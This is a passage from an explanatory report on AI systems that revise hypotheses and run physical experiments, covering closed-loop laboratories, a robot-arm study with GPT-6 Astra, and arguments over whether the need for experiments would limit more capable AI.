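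Wang and colleagues also built a simulated room with a locked door and three keys. The red key matched the door but did not open it. The blue key worked for the first 20 episodes, and then, without warning, only the green one did. In the version with the strictest conditions for picking up the target box, Claude Haiku 4.5 with EvoBelief succeeded in 62% of episodes before the change and 95% after it. It never succeeded when the researchers stopped it from using what it had learned. They had used these runs while developing EvoBelief, but in new runs it still succeeded in about 70% of episodes, compared with 1% without learned rules.

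When Wang and colleagues removed the deliberate experiments, EvoBelief did no better than the unaided model in this room, because the important rules never gained enough support. In another task, the agent had to find a formula relating a property of a crystal to the setting of a simulated reactor. GPT-5.4 with EvoBelief solved 10 of 12 normal versions and 7 of 12 harder ones. Agents using the other harnesses solved none, but they completed most of the intermediate steps, so they could operate the equipment.

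Yu and colleagues report similar benefits from a harness called EpiCompass. It records which results support or contradict each hypothesis and prompts the model to review the whole record before submitting an answer. The harness reduced unsupported claims and failures to revise, and it improved results on all three sets of simulated tasks they tried.

A written procedure can also make an agent's reasoning easier to check. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* has the agent give each hypothesis a probability and allows it to change that probability only if it attaches evidence. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or more and refuted at 20% or less. In tests with GPT-5.5, the agent had to explain why a computer model of atomic forces favored certain crystal structures. It gave one textbook explanation a 50% chance and lowered this to 14% after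 testing. It then proposed a modified version at 58%, which it lowered to 18% after further tests.

Agents that planned their work without the protocol made no explicit belief updates in three runs. But they had nowhere to record degrees of belief, so they may have changed their minds without stating a probability. The agent using the protocol never overturned a hypothesis that it had initially considered more than 70% likely. It may have been overconfident and not tested those hypotheses rigorously enough, or it may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses.

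### What the model still has to supply

A procedure like EvoSCM works better with a more capable model. In the worlds with unfamiliar physics, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, succeeded on its first attempt only 15% of the time with EvoSCM, far less often than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When Zhao and colleagues gave the Qwen model the causal models that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed, its success rate rose to 40%, so it could use a good hypothesis much more often than it could develop one.

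Less capable models may be particularly weak at designing the next experiment. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten models simulated chemical reactions and asked which of 20 known mechanisms was at work. The model chose the starting concentrations for each of five experiments. After each one, a program reported how well every mechanism fitted the results so far.

Weaker models often narrowed down the list of possible mechanisms correctly and could explain how the remaining ones differed. They were less reliable at choosing an experiment to distinguish between those mechanisms or predicting what each would produce. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose better experiments than two standard statistical methods, but a program that could simulate every mechanism in advance did even better.

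The task made belief revision unusually easy, because the program had already calculated which mechanisms fitted. Two of the ten models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored the written reasoning, but Kuroki and colleagues excluded the scores each model gave its own work. They had chemists check some of the remaining scores, and the checks supported the prediction scores more clearly than those for experiment design.

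It is harder to tell whether training can teach models the same habits. Ríos-García and colleagues propose using their tasks to reward good scientific reasoning directly, but have not trained a model this way. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is indirect evidence that training helps, because Astra did not need the Provider Adapter to reach the higher score. Newer models might revise their beliefs more readily, or make better first guesses and need to revise less.

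A harness that always accompanies the model may be enough for a user who only wants correct answers, but its limits appear when a problem does not fit the form its designers chose. EvoSCM can propose a hidden cause, but the simulation fixes what it can measure and change. The models in Kuroki and colleagues' tests could not add a mechanism to the existing twenty. The Wrights had to build a new instrument, which neither procedure allows.

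## What happens when a digitally trained model runs physical experiments?

Unlike a model in a simulation, a model connected to real instruments can encounter effects that nobody specified in advance, such as an ingredient that drops out of solution or a scrap of paper that clings to a robot's finger. Several groups reported such systems in 2026. The systems differ in how much people decided beforehand and in whether a bad result led to a new setting or a new explanation.

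### The closed loop

In a closed loop, each experiment's result determines the next experiment. The system forms a hypothesis, plans a test and translates the plan into instructions for machines. Instruments measure what happens, and the system uses the measurements to revise its plan. People can still do some of this work, so a closed-loop laboratory may be far from running by itself.

AI systems were running closed-loop experiments before language models existed. Jan Żytkow and colleagues connected an AI system to laboratory equipment in 1990, according to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Ross King's team later built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*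 reports that researchers confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand. But Adam could reason only about biology that its builders had encoded in logic, whereas a pretrained language model can draw on anything in its training data.

King distinguishes a self-driving laboratory from an AI Scientist. A self-driving laboratory chooses and runs experiments within a set area, mainly to optimise something. An AI Scientist also revises hypotheses or theories. For example, a baker is optimising when she tries different oven temperatures until the bread rises. If she concludes that the yeast was dead, she has revised her hypothesis about why the bread didn't rise.

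### GPT-5 and a cheaper way to make protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with machinery taken from broken-open cells, rather than inside living cells. The mixture contains cell extract, DNA that encodes the protein and many cheaper ingredients, and their interactions are hard to predict. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

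The two companies set the goal of making one fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. They also supplied the list of ingredients, and GPT-5 chose how much of each to use. It designed mixtures for plates with 384 small wells. A program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out, and Ginkgo's software turned the rest into instructions for the robots. An instrument then measured how brightly each well glowed, which showed how much protein the mixture had made. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed more plates.

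OpenAI reports testing more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues give these as totals for the whole project and report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous benchmark of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

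| Round | Plates | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Nothing but GPT-5's general knowledge | Some protein, but inconsistent measurements |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, a computer, the benchmark paper, fuller data, better extract and DNA | Large improvement in both |
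| 5 | 62 | Little change from round 4 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 6 | 128 | Experts' scoring guide for selecting designs | Similar cost per litre, higher yield |

GPT-5 had no experimental results to use in the first round. Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI recalls in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that the researchers were surprised to get any protein at all. GPT-5 flagged in its notes that wells with the same mixture gave very different yields, with a spread of more than 40% of their average. Ginkgo's staff examined the ingredients by hand and found that some were too concentrated for the robots to measure accurately and others were forming solids. They changed the solutions, and the typical spread fell to 17%.

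GPT-5 also kept suggesting ingredients that were not on its list. The researchers asked it to rank them and bought the ones they could find. Several ended up in the best mixtures. Jewett's laboratory had found some of these important, but GPT-5 suggested them before it received that laboratory's paper. It could therefore propose new variables, but it depended on people to add them.

The large improvement in the fourth round followed several simultaneous changes. GPT-5 could now search the literature and analyse data with a computer. It received the benchmark paper and much fuller records, including the robots' handling errors and how long each plate had actually incubated. Ginkgo's staff had also improved the extract and the DNA. Smith and colleagues credit these changes together, and the results don't show how much GPT-5 would have improved with only one of them.

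### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

The 40% saving came from both a cheaper mixture and a higher yield. The mixture's cost fell from $1,676 to about $1,283 a litre, a drop of $393. In the benchmark, the ingredients other than extract and DNA cost only about $144 a litre, so most of the drop must have come from using less extract and DNA. The Ginkgo robots used the same amounts of these two in every standard reaction, both lower than in the benchmark, so GPT-5 probably did not choose those reductions. Its contribution was to find mixtures of the other ingredients that worked well with less extract and DNA.

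Even the higher yield may not come entirely from the recipe. Smith and colleagues took the benchmark figures from the Stanford laboratory's paper, and that laboratory had used its own extract. A better extract could raise the yield of many mixtures. Running the Stanford recipe with Ginkgo's extract would show how much of the difference came from the recipe.

The 40% figure also comes from small tubes that people prepared by hand. The mixtures get more oxygen in tubes than in the wells and make much more protein. The cheapest mixture per gram yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but 0.29 in the wells, the lowest well yield of the six best mixtures. The loop was therefore optimising performance in the wells, a rough substitute for the tube result that OpenAI announced, and people had to retest a varied selection of mixtures in tubes to find the cheapest. Another of the six did well in both.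 It yielded about 0.72 grams per litre in the wells, compared with an estimated 0.25 for the benchmark, although its well measurements varied widely.

GPT-5 chose the ingredients, but that did not automatically tell it what each one did. In the last round, mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for mixtures without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilises the DNA and other molecules involved. But GPT-5 had chosen the other ingredients too, and it may have added spermidine mostly to mixtures that were already good. The same kind of confounding made a harmful drug look beneficial in the invented hospital records. To isolate spermidine's effect, GPT-5 would have had to compare mixtures that differed only in spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say these explanations need further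 experiments.

This was a self-driving laboratory by King's distinction, because GPT-5 mainly adjusted amounts within a list, although the list grew at its suggestion. The study did not compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program given the same robots, so it cannot show how much a language model's knowledge helped. Jewett nevertheless called the result "a pretty big deal".

People wrote all the robots' protocols, made the extract, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and ran the tests in tubes. Only two of the 480 plates had serious faults in GPT-5's designs. In one, a mistake in converting units left out every ingredient GPT-5 was supposed to add except two sugars, and the plate made no protein.

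The 40% saving also applies to only one protein. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make 12 others, a standard test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### A failed prediction about yeast

A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden came closer to changing an explanation. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, including King as senior author, used it to study how brewer's yeast responds to chemical stress.

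The system's hypotheses came from logical rules and measurements of yeast cells, not from the language model. According to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, a formal logic program searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology and produced 735 sets of rules. The researchers combined these with measurements of the chemicals inside the cells to get 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The language model then helped design experiments that the laboratory could run and translated them into instructions for the machines.

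The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids. Robots grew the yeast and took samples, but people carried plates between workstations and refilled supplies. Some of the predictions failed. Arginine, for example, did not protect yeast from lithium. Another amino acid, glutamate, made yeast more sensitive to spermine. But contrary to the system's prediction, glutamate did not build up inside the cells, so some other chemical may have caused the sensitivity.

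The most interesting result came after measurements failed to support another of the system's predictions, that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid by a particular mechanism. The researchers fed the measurements back into the system. A statistical model ranked chemicals that might better explain resistance and pointed to aminoadipate, which yeast makes while producing lysine. The system then proposed a new hypothesis, and the laboratory tested it. Yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each additional millimole per litre of aminoadipate.

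This was a real but modest belief revision. A physical result prompted it and a new test followed, but the new hypothesis only replaced one chemical in the old hypothesis with another. The system could look for alternatives among the chemicals its instruments measured, but it could not hypothesize that the yeast's response depended on something else.

The system also used old results to avoid unnecessary experiments. It proposed that proline would help yeast resist formic acid, but its database already contained measurements from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control. Those measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave it a lower priority.

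Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that their work shows the potential for reliable machine-driven discovery. The aminoadipate result is evidence of discovery, but people still chose which hypotheses to test and returned the crucial data to the system. The system could generate 1,933 hypotheses, but we can infer little from that number about how many are true.

### Thousands of operations in the right order

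AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is more impressive for carrying out experiments than for explaining their results. Wu, Wang and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published the team's paper on 4 November 2026.

A person types a request, and several AI agents divide the work. They search the literature, select materials, design the procedure, write code for the instruments and analyse the results, which they can use to adjust the next attempt. According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, the researchers enabled the agents to operate unfamiliar equipment by giving them a plain-language description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to call it from code. Other software checks the agents' programs, tracks the instruments and decides when each can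 run.

In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back without errors, using 11,382 instrument operations (中村, 2026, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*). Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) lists other results from the *Nature* paper. AutoDNA ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster, matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes, and identified a cancer mutation that a clinic had already detected. People restocked the laboratory and maintained the machines.

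In each demonstration, the researchers knew beforehand what success would look like, such as recovered data that matched the original. AutoDNA may have had to adjust its settings to match the experts' yields, but none of these results shows that it replaced a mistaken explanation of how something works. The Chalmers system generated many hypotheses but needed people to move its plates, while AutoDNA coordinated more than 20 types of instrument to pursue results that people had specified. Skill at generating hypotheses is therefore poor evidence of skill at coordinating instruments, and vice versa.

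A closed loop also depends on interpreting its measurements correctly. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. They corrected the paper after outside scientists questioned the claim, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. In 2024, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued that the lab's automated analysis had misidentified many of the products. If a system misreads its results, it will plan its next experiments based on the mistake.

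In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Among those with access to mid-2025 language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that written advice from those models did not replace practice. However, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may give better advice.

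### GPT-6 Astra with a pair of robot arms

The laboratories above give a model prepared materials and a measurement, but a model that controls a robot also has to handle physical contact, including missed grasps and slipping objects. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot with two arms, simple grippers and three cameras. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether a general model can learn from physical contact while in use.

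At each step, Astra received images and the arms' positions, then sent one movement command with a note explaining the command's purpose. It could make up to 100 decisions per attempt. The researchers chose 12 tasks, ran each one three times under each condition, and had people judge the results. Astra's parameters stayed the same throughout.

Without memory, Astra saw only the current scene. In the memory condition, it also received its earlier images, commands and notes, and a record of what had happened. The third condition added LEXP, a harness with a planner and an experience module. The planner divides the task into steps and proposes a method for the current step. The experience module compares what the robot tried with what the cameras show, gives Astra brief advice and writes down lessons for later.

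Each lesson records when it applies, which attempts support it, what they do not establish and which other explanations remain possible. New evidence can replace an old lesson. If a lesson conflicts with the current images, the module is told to trust the images. Lessons can carry over to the next attempt at the same task.

| Task | Astra, no memory | Astra, memory | Astra, LEXP | Claude Opus 5.5, memory |
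|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a ping-pong ball | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Pick up a cable tie | 0/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Pick up a key | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Pick up a hex key | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stand a bottle up | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| Reach a distant soft toy | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Move bread with tongs | 0/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Lift a potato chip unbroken | 0/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
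| Sweep up debris | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Fold a towel | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Sort rubbish and toiletries | 0/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| Find the drawer with stickers | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 2/36 | 19/36 | 23/36 | 11/36 |

Memory made the largest difference. Astra failed all three attempts to pick up a key without memory, but succeeded every time with it. A model without memory has no record of what it just did or whether it worked, so some of the improvement may come from keeping track of a sequence of movements, and some from learning how the object behaves. Zeng and colleagues say they have not established which parts of the history helped.

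The evidence for LEXP itself is weaker. If it made no difference, a lead of at least four successes in 36 trials would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The entire net gain came from three tasks (moving bread, sorting and finding the drawer), where successes rose from 3 in 9 with memory alone to 7 in 9 with LEXP. On the other nine tasks, each succeeded 16 times in 27. Without the stored lessons, LEXP succeeded on the three tasks only 3 times in 9, and without the planner, 4 times in 9. These results suggest that both parts help with longer tasks, but nine trials are too few to be confident.

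The records of individual attempts show more clearly how Astra responded to a failure. In the sorting task, the robot opened its gripper over the bin, but a piece of paper stayed caught on one finger. The experience module detected from the images that the paper had not fallen, and sent Astra an instruction to change the gripper's angle and check for a visible gap before counting the step as finished. Astra turned the wrist and the paper dropped. Opening the gripper should have released the paper, so the failure was an anomaly, and it led to a correction.

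In the bread task, Astra used a lesson from one physical attempt in later attempts without being retrained. In the first attempt, the bread was between the shafts of the tongs and the tips were hard to see. Astra took 333 seconds to find a movement that gave the camera a better view. The module recorded when such an inspection was useful. In the next two attempts, Astra moved the camera on its free arm to inspect the tips after 88 and 83 seconds. Zeng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the process, and three attempts are too few to show that lessons usually save time.

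Astra never succeeded at sweeping or folding a towel in the main tests. Both tasks require the two arms to work together, and a towel also changes shape as the robot handles it. In separate trials, after being shown a video of a person folding a towel without mistakes, Astra grasped the near corners, tried again when the fold failed, and eventually gave up. After a video that included a mistake and a recovery, it checked that it had caught the edge, and it brought the towel closer.

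Benefits also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 with memory succeeded in 11 of 36 trials and matched Astra with LEXP on the drawer task. GPT-5.6 Sol with memory failed all 36, although it had done very well in the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a specialised harness. Its failure on the robot suggests that a model can be good at discovering the rules of a game and still be far from able to handle objects.

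*Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) also suggests that Astra can reuse experience. The researchers had Astra write a summary of a successful attempt in a simulated lift lobby and tested whether such records helped in later attempts. They then ran 12 trials with a physical robot in a different lobby, and report that recorded experience and knowledge of the robot's body saved time.

None of the 12 LEXP tasks involved a mechanism unfamiliar to Astra. It had to find out whether a grasp had worked or which drawer held the stickers, but the keys, bottles and drawers behaved in familiar ways. An air fryer whose drawer is held shut by a hidden catch would be a harder test. LEXP could record the failed pull and any movement that released the drawer, an advantage over robot models whose memory covers only a few seconds, but it is still unknown whether Astra would infer that there was a catch.

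### Does a closed loop remove the difference between AI and people?

The mathematician and writer Sarah Constantin argues that running physical experiments removes an important difference in principle between how AI and people learn. Most AI for science, she points out, analyses data that people have collected. Such a system may find connections that no person has noticed, but she would not call it an AI scientist until it takes part in physical experiments. An AI that can suggest an experiment, see the result and try again can learn about causes as people do. Babies learn to walk by experimenting, which is also how animals learn how objects behave.

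The valve example supports her, because moving the valves answered a question that could not be answered from the log. The 2026 systems show that a digitally trained model can use physical evidence when it is able to run experiments. GPT-5 obtained results for mixtures that nobody had reported, the Chalmers system replaced a failed hypothesis, and Astra changed its movements after seeing their effects.

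A loop gives a system the opportunity to learn about causes, but the system can fail to use it. GPT-5 compared mixtures with and without spermidine but did not control for their other ingredients. Agents in digital tests have also obtained results and then not used them. People can make both mistakes, so neither shows a difference in principle between people and AI, but connecting a model to laboratory instruments is not enough to get reliable explanations.

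People also decided what each system could change and measure, which limits the comparison with a baby. A baby that loses interest in one toy can pick up another, taste it or throw it. GPT-5 could see from its data that matching wells gave different results, but it could not look into the bottles, so Ginkgo's staff had to discover that some ingredients were forming solids. Written results often leave out this kind of practical investigation.

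Constantin partly anticipates this objection. She would prefer a system that learns from detailed sensor records of how physical projects fail and how people repair them, including the practical knowledge that tables of results leave out. GPT-5 at first received little more than protein yields. Its mixtures improved sharply once it also received records of handling errors and actual incubation times, but it was given the benchmark paper and better materials at the same time. A fairer test of her suggestion would give one copy of the model the detailed records and another only the yields, and let both direct the same robots. Adding a camera over the ingredient bottles would show whether a model could find the solids on its own.

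## Would the need for physical experiments limit more capable AI?

GPT-5 got no results for its protein mixtures until Ginkgo's robots had filled the wells and the reactions had run, however quickly it designed them. A more capable model would have had to wait too. Some people argue that experiments therefore limit what any AI can know, because reasoning cannot supply a missing observation. Others make the more modest claim that experiments limit how fast an AI can make progress. Both claims are about systems more capable than any that exist, so the evidence is mostly arguments, arithmetic and historical cases.

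### Three frames of a falling apple

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) watching a falling apple on a webcam could think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be considering Einstein's.

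In the story, a world full of Einsteins receives pictures from another universe through the flickering of stars, at one bit per second. The first picture takes about seven weeks to arrive. After ten years, scientists still have two leading theories of what it shows. The start of a second picture settles the question, and after a third, physicists have to make a major change to their laws of motion. Yudkowsky wants to show how much they could learn from so little data, but even they need new data to choose between theories and correct their mistakes.

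Yudkowsky accepts that, in theory, each additional bit of data can rule out on average no more than half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 20 bits could narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to one, and a single small webcam image contains over 7 million bits before compression. The amount of data is therefore not the main obstacle. But a bit is useful only if it depends on which hypothesis is true, as he also says, and most of the bits in a picture of an apple have nothing to do with gravity.

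A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames could not support such a conclusion. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts from rest. In the first three frames, the apple is 0, 0.5 and 2.2 cm below its starting point. It is speeding up, but three positions give only one value for the acceleration, so they cannot show whether it is constant. They also cannot show what causes it. The camera could be inside an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or the attraction could depend on an unseen property such as electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an object out of view with more than 10²⁵ times the apple's mass, so a reasoner that favours simple explanations has little reason to choose it.

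Filming two apples would make matters worse, because they would fall side by side without visibly moving closer, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, each would move about a billionth of a metre toward the other, and a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times too small, but this does not affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between laboratory objects in 1798, but he needed equipment designed for the purpose, including heavy lead balls, a delicate hanging balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

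Some readers objected that a powerful reasoner could also infer a good deal of physics from the shadows, colours and light-bending drops of water in a real photograph. titotal had anticipated this objection and illustrated the post with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. An AI that inferred Einstein's theory from these pictures would have inferred a law that played no part in producing them.

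The disagreement depends partly on what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that the AI would consider general relativity fairly likely, which three frames of video cannot justify. The weaker claim, that the AI would think of the theory, is easier to defend, because one of the alternatives titotal lists, an accelerating spaceship, closely resembles the idea that led Einstein to it. But a hypothesis is of little practical use while many others fit the data equally well.

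titotal also points out that no real AI would be so short of information. It could simply read about general relativity. The ceiling matters for things nobody has recorded, from an undiscovered law to whether jam has dried in the thread of a particular jar. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

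### Working out what to do from the rules

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, offers a more general argument against the need for trial and error. He describes a rule of thumb as a record that action A tends to achieve goal G in environment E. Anyone who knows exactly how E behaves can work out which action achieves G, so practice adds no information. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see without playing any practice games that the centre is a good opening square, because four of the eight winning lines pass through it.

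The argument works for noughts and crosses, but it assumes that the reasoner already knows E. An engineer who knows that valve X moves valve Y can decide whether to bet on Y without ever having placed a bet. But if she has only the valve log, she can't tell which of at least three mechanisms produced it, and the causal hierarchy theorem shows that this kind of ambiguity is normal.

Ruthenis partly concedes this, accepting that in practice we aren't given the rules and that experience is often the most efficient way to learn them. He claims more narrowly that experience helps only by revealing how the environment works, so it need not involve the final task. For example, engineers could in principle build a rocket that flew the first time by running smaller experiments that didn't involve rockets at all. One reader replied that Ruthenis had not named any major piece of physical engineering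 that people had achieved without trials. The rocket example also replaces some experiments with others, so it does not show that an AI could do without experiments.

Even someone who knows the rules may be unable to calculate what follows from them. Quantum mechanics gives an equation for the electrons in table salt, but one sodium atom and one chlorine atom together have 28 electrons. Allowing each electron just ten positions along each of three dimensions gives 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations and check them against measurements of real crystals. A more capable AI might find better approximations, but it would usually need measurements to learn where they failed.

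### What did Einstein need?

People who disagree about how much the need for experiments would limit AI often cite Einstein. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents him as someone who deduced a great deal from very little data. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that its gravity bent their light as he had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could already tell he was right, because his theory explained the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. They say scientists insist on new predictions partly because people are prone to hindsight bias and may adjust a theory to fit what they already know. A better reasoner would need that safeguard less.

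Mercury is a good example for them, because Einstein's theory had no number he could have adjusted to match the planet's orbit. However, they exaggerate the delay when they say it took eight years to test the theory on new data. Only three and a half years passed between the final equations and the eclipse.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a different lesson from the same history. He points out that AI models usually learn from their prediction errors. When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory left almost no error to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the rate at which an object falls doesn't depend on its mass. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that an AI driven by prediction error would have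 done much the same. That would have been sensible, since irregularities in Uranus's orbit had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846.

According to Zahavy, Einstein made progress by imagining physical situations. A person falling from a roof would not feel gravity, and a physicist in an accelerating box in space would see dropped objects "fall" to the floor. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from inside the box. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* contrasts this with a doctor matching symptoms to a disease. Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known explanations as the doctor does, but thinks they cannot invent one that nobody has put into words. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds where they could, for example, cut the cable of a lift and see what happens.

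The two accounts are compatible because Yudkowsky and Soares describe what a very capable reasoner could do with existing records, while Zahavy describes systems trained as they are today. Einstein needed other people's measurements but did not need to run a new experiment himself.

Prediction error also mattered more than Zahavy suggests. Einstein published a draft theory in 1913 that had the wrong equations. By the summer of 1915 he knew it did not explain Mercury's orbit, and in November he announced new equations that did. The anomaly gave him a reason to reject the draft and confidence in its replacement, although it had not started his search.

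Zahavy's argument applies best to a network trained only to predict planetary positions, like the one Vafa and colleagues tested. A language model can also look for contradictions between theories while in use, without a prediction error to reduce. Zahavy accepts that a language model might have noticed the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism, but doubts that it could have found the principle that resolved the conflict. This is hard to test with a current model because its training data already includes Einstein's answer.

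An AI that reasons better can find more of what existing records imply, but it cannot choose between explanations that fit all those records equally well. Once it can use a laboratory, its progress depends on how long it takes to run the tests that distinguish between them.

### How much time would faster thinking save?

The time a project takes can be divided into thinking and waiting:

T = H / S + n × t / m

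Here T is the total time, H is how long people would spend thinking, and S is how many times faster the AI thinks. The project needs n tests, each test takes time t, and the laboratory runs m tests at once.

Suppose a project needs 30 months of human thinking and 30 tests of one month each, and every test depends on the result of the one before. The table shows what happens when an AI thinks 1,000 times faster than people, and then when it also needs fewer tests.

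| Situation | Thinking (months) | Testing (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 30 tests | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| AI, 30 tests | 0.03 | 30 | About 30 |
| AI, 10 tests | 0.03 | 10 | About 10 |

Thinking 1,000 times faster only halves the total, and thinking a million times faster would save about one more day. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it on the If Anyone Builds It page with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

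Running tests at the same time can save a lot of time, but usually requires more tests. Suppose a chemist wants the lowest of 1,024 doses that works, knows that the highest one does, and each test takes a month. If she tests one dose at a time and halves the range each time, she needs ten tests and ten months. If she can run 31 tests at once, she can divide the range into 32 parts, find the part that contains the dose she wants, and divide that into 32 again. This takes 62 tests but only two months. With 1,023 tests at once, she could finish in one month.

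She can plan all of this in advance because she knows what she is looking for. Ginkgo's staff could not have planned to test whether ingredients were forming solids until they saw inconsistent results and looked for the cause. When an unexpected result changes the question, the next test can't start until that result is in.

### Ways to need fewer or faster tests

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fast-thinking AI would not simply wait for experiments to finish. They suggest several methods of reducing the delay by running fewer tests, shorter tests or more tests at once. The last column of the table gives a situation in which each method would fail.

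| Proposal | Effect on testing | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing observations | Fewer tests | The observations fit several explanations |
| Test many things at once and untangle the results | Fewer tests | Different causes would produce the same results |
| Build something that works under any of the ten best guesses | Fewer tests | All ten guesses are wrong |
| Find a quicker test that is just as reliable | Shorter tests | The quick test measures something slightly different |
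| Build devices that run experiments faster | Shorter tests | The devices need long tests of their own |
| Run many cheap, less reliable tests together | More tests at once | The tests all share the same error |

Materials scientists already use heat to speed up ageing tests. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature. Heating a plastic to 40°C above its normal temperature should therefore age it 16 times faster, so ten years of wear would take seven and a half months. But the result is misleading if the heat causes damage that would never occur at normal temperatures, and finding that out may require a slow test.

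Combining cheap, unreliable tests can also give a reliable answer. If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 21 independent tests is right about 97% of the time. But if a drug works in mice and not in people, repeating the mouse experiment 21 times will make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that intelligent people can remove bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. This supports the idea that researchers can find ways to take measurements faster, although they still had to take them. The finished map left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that other scientists did not finish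 mapping until 2022.

Their other example is the space probe. Software engineers test constantly because tests are cheap, whereas probe designers put great effort into getting everything right before launch. They also include general-purpose instruments so that scientists can try new experiments from Earth. Careful thought clearly replaces some flights, but not all physical testing, since engineers also shake, heat and freeze probes on the ground before launching them.

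### Patients, weather and laboratory work

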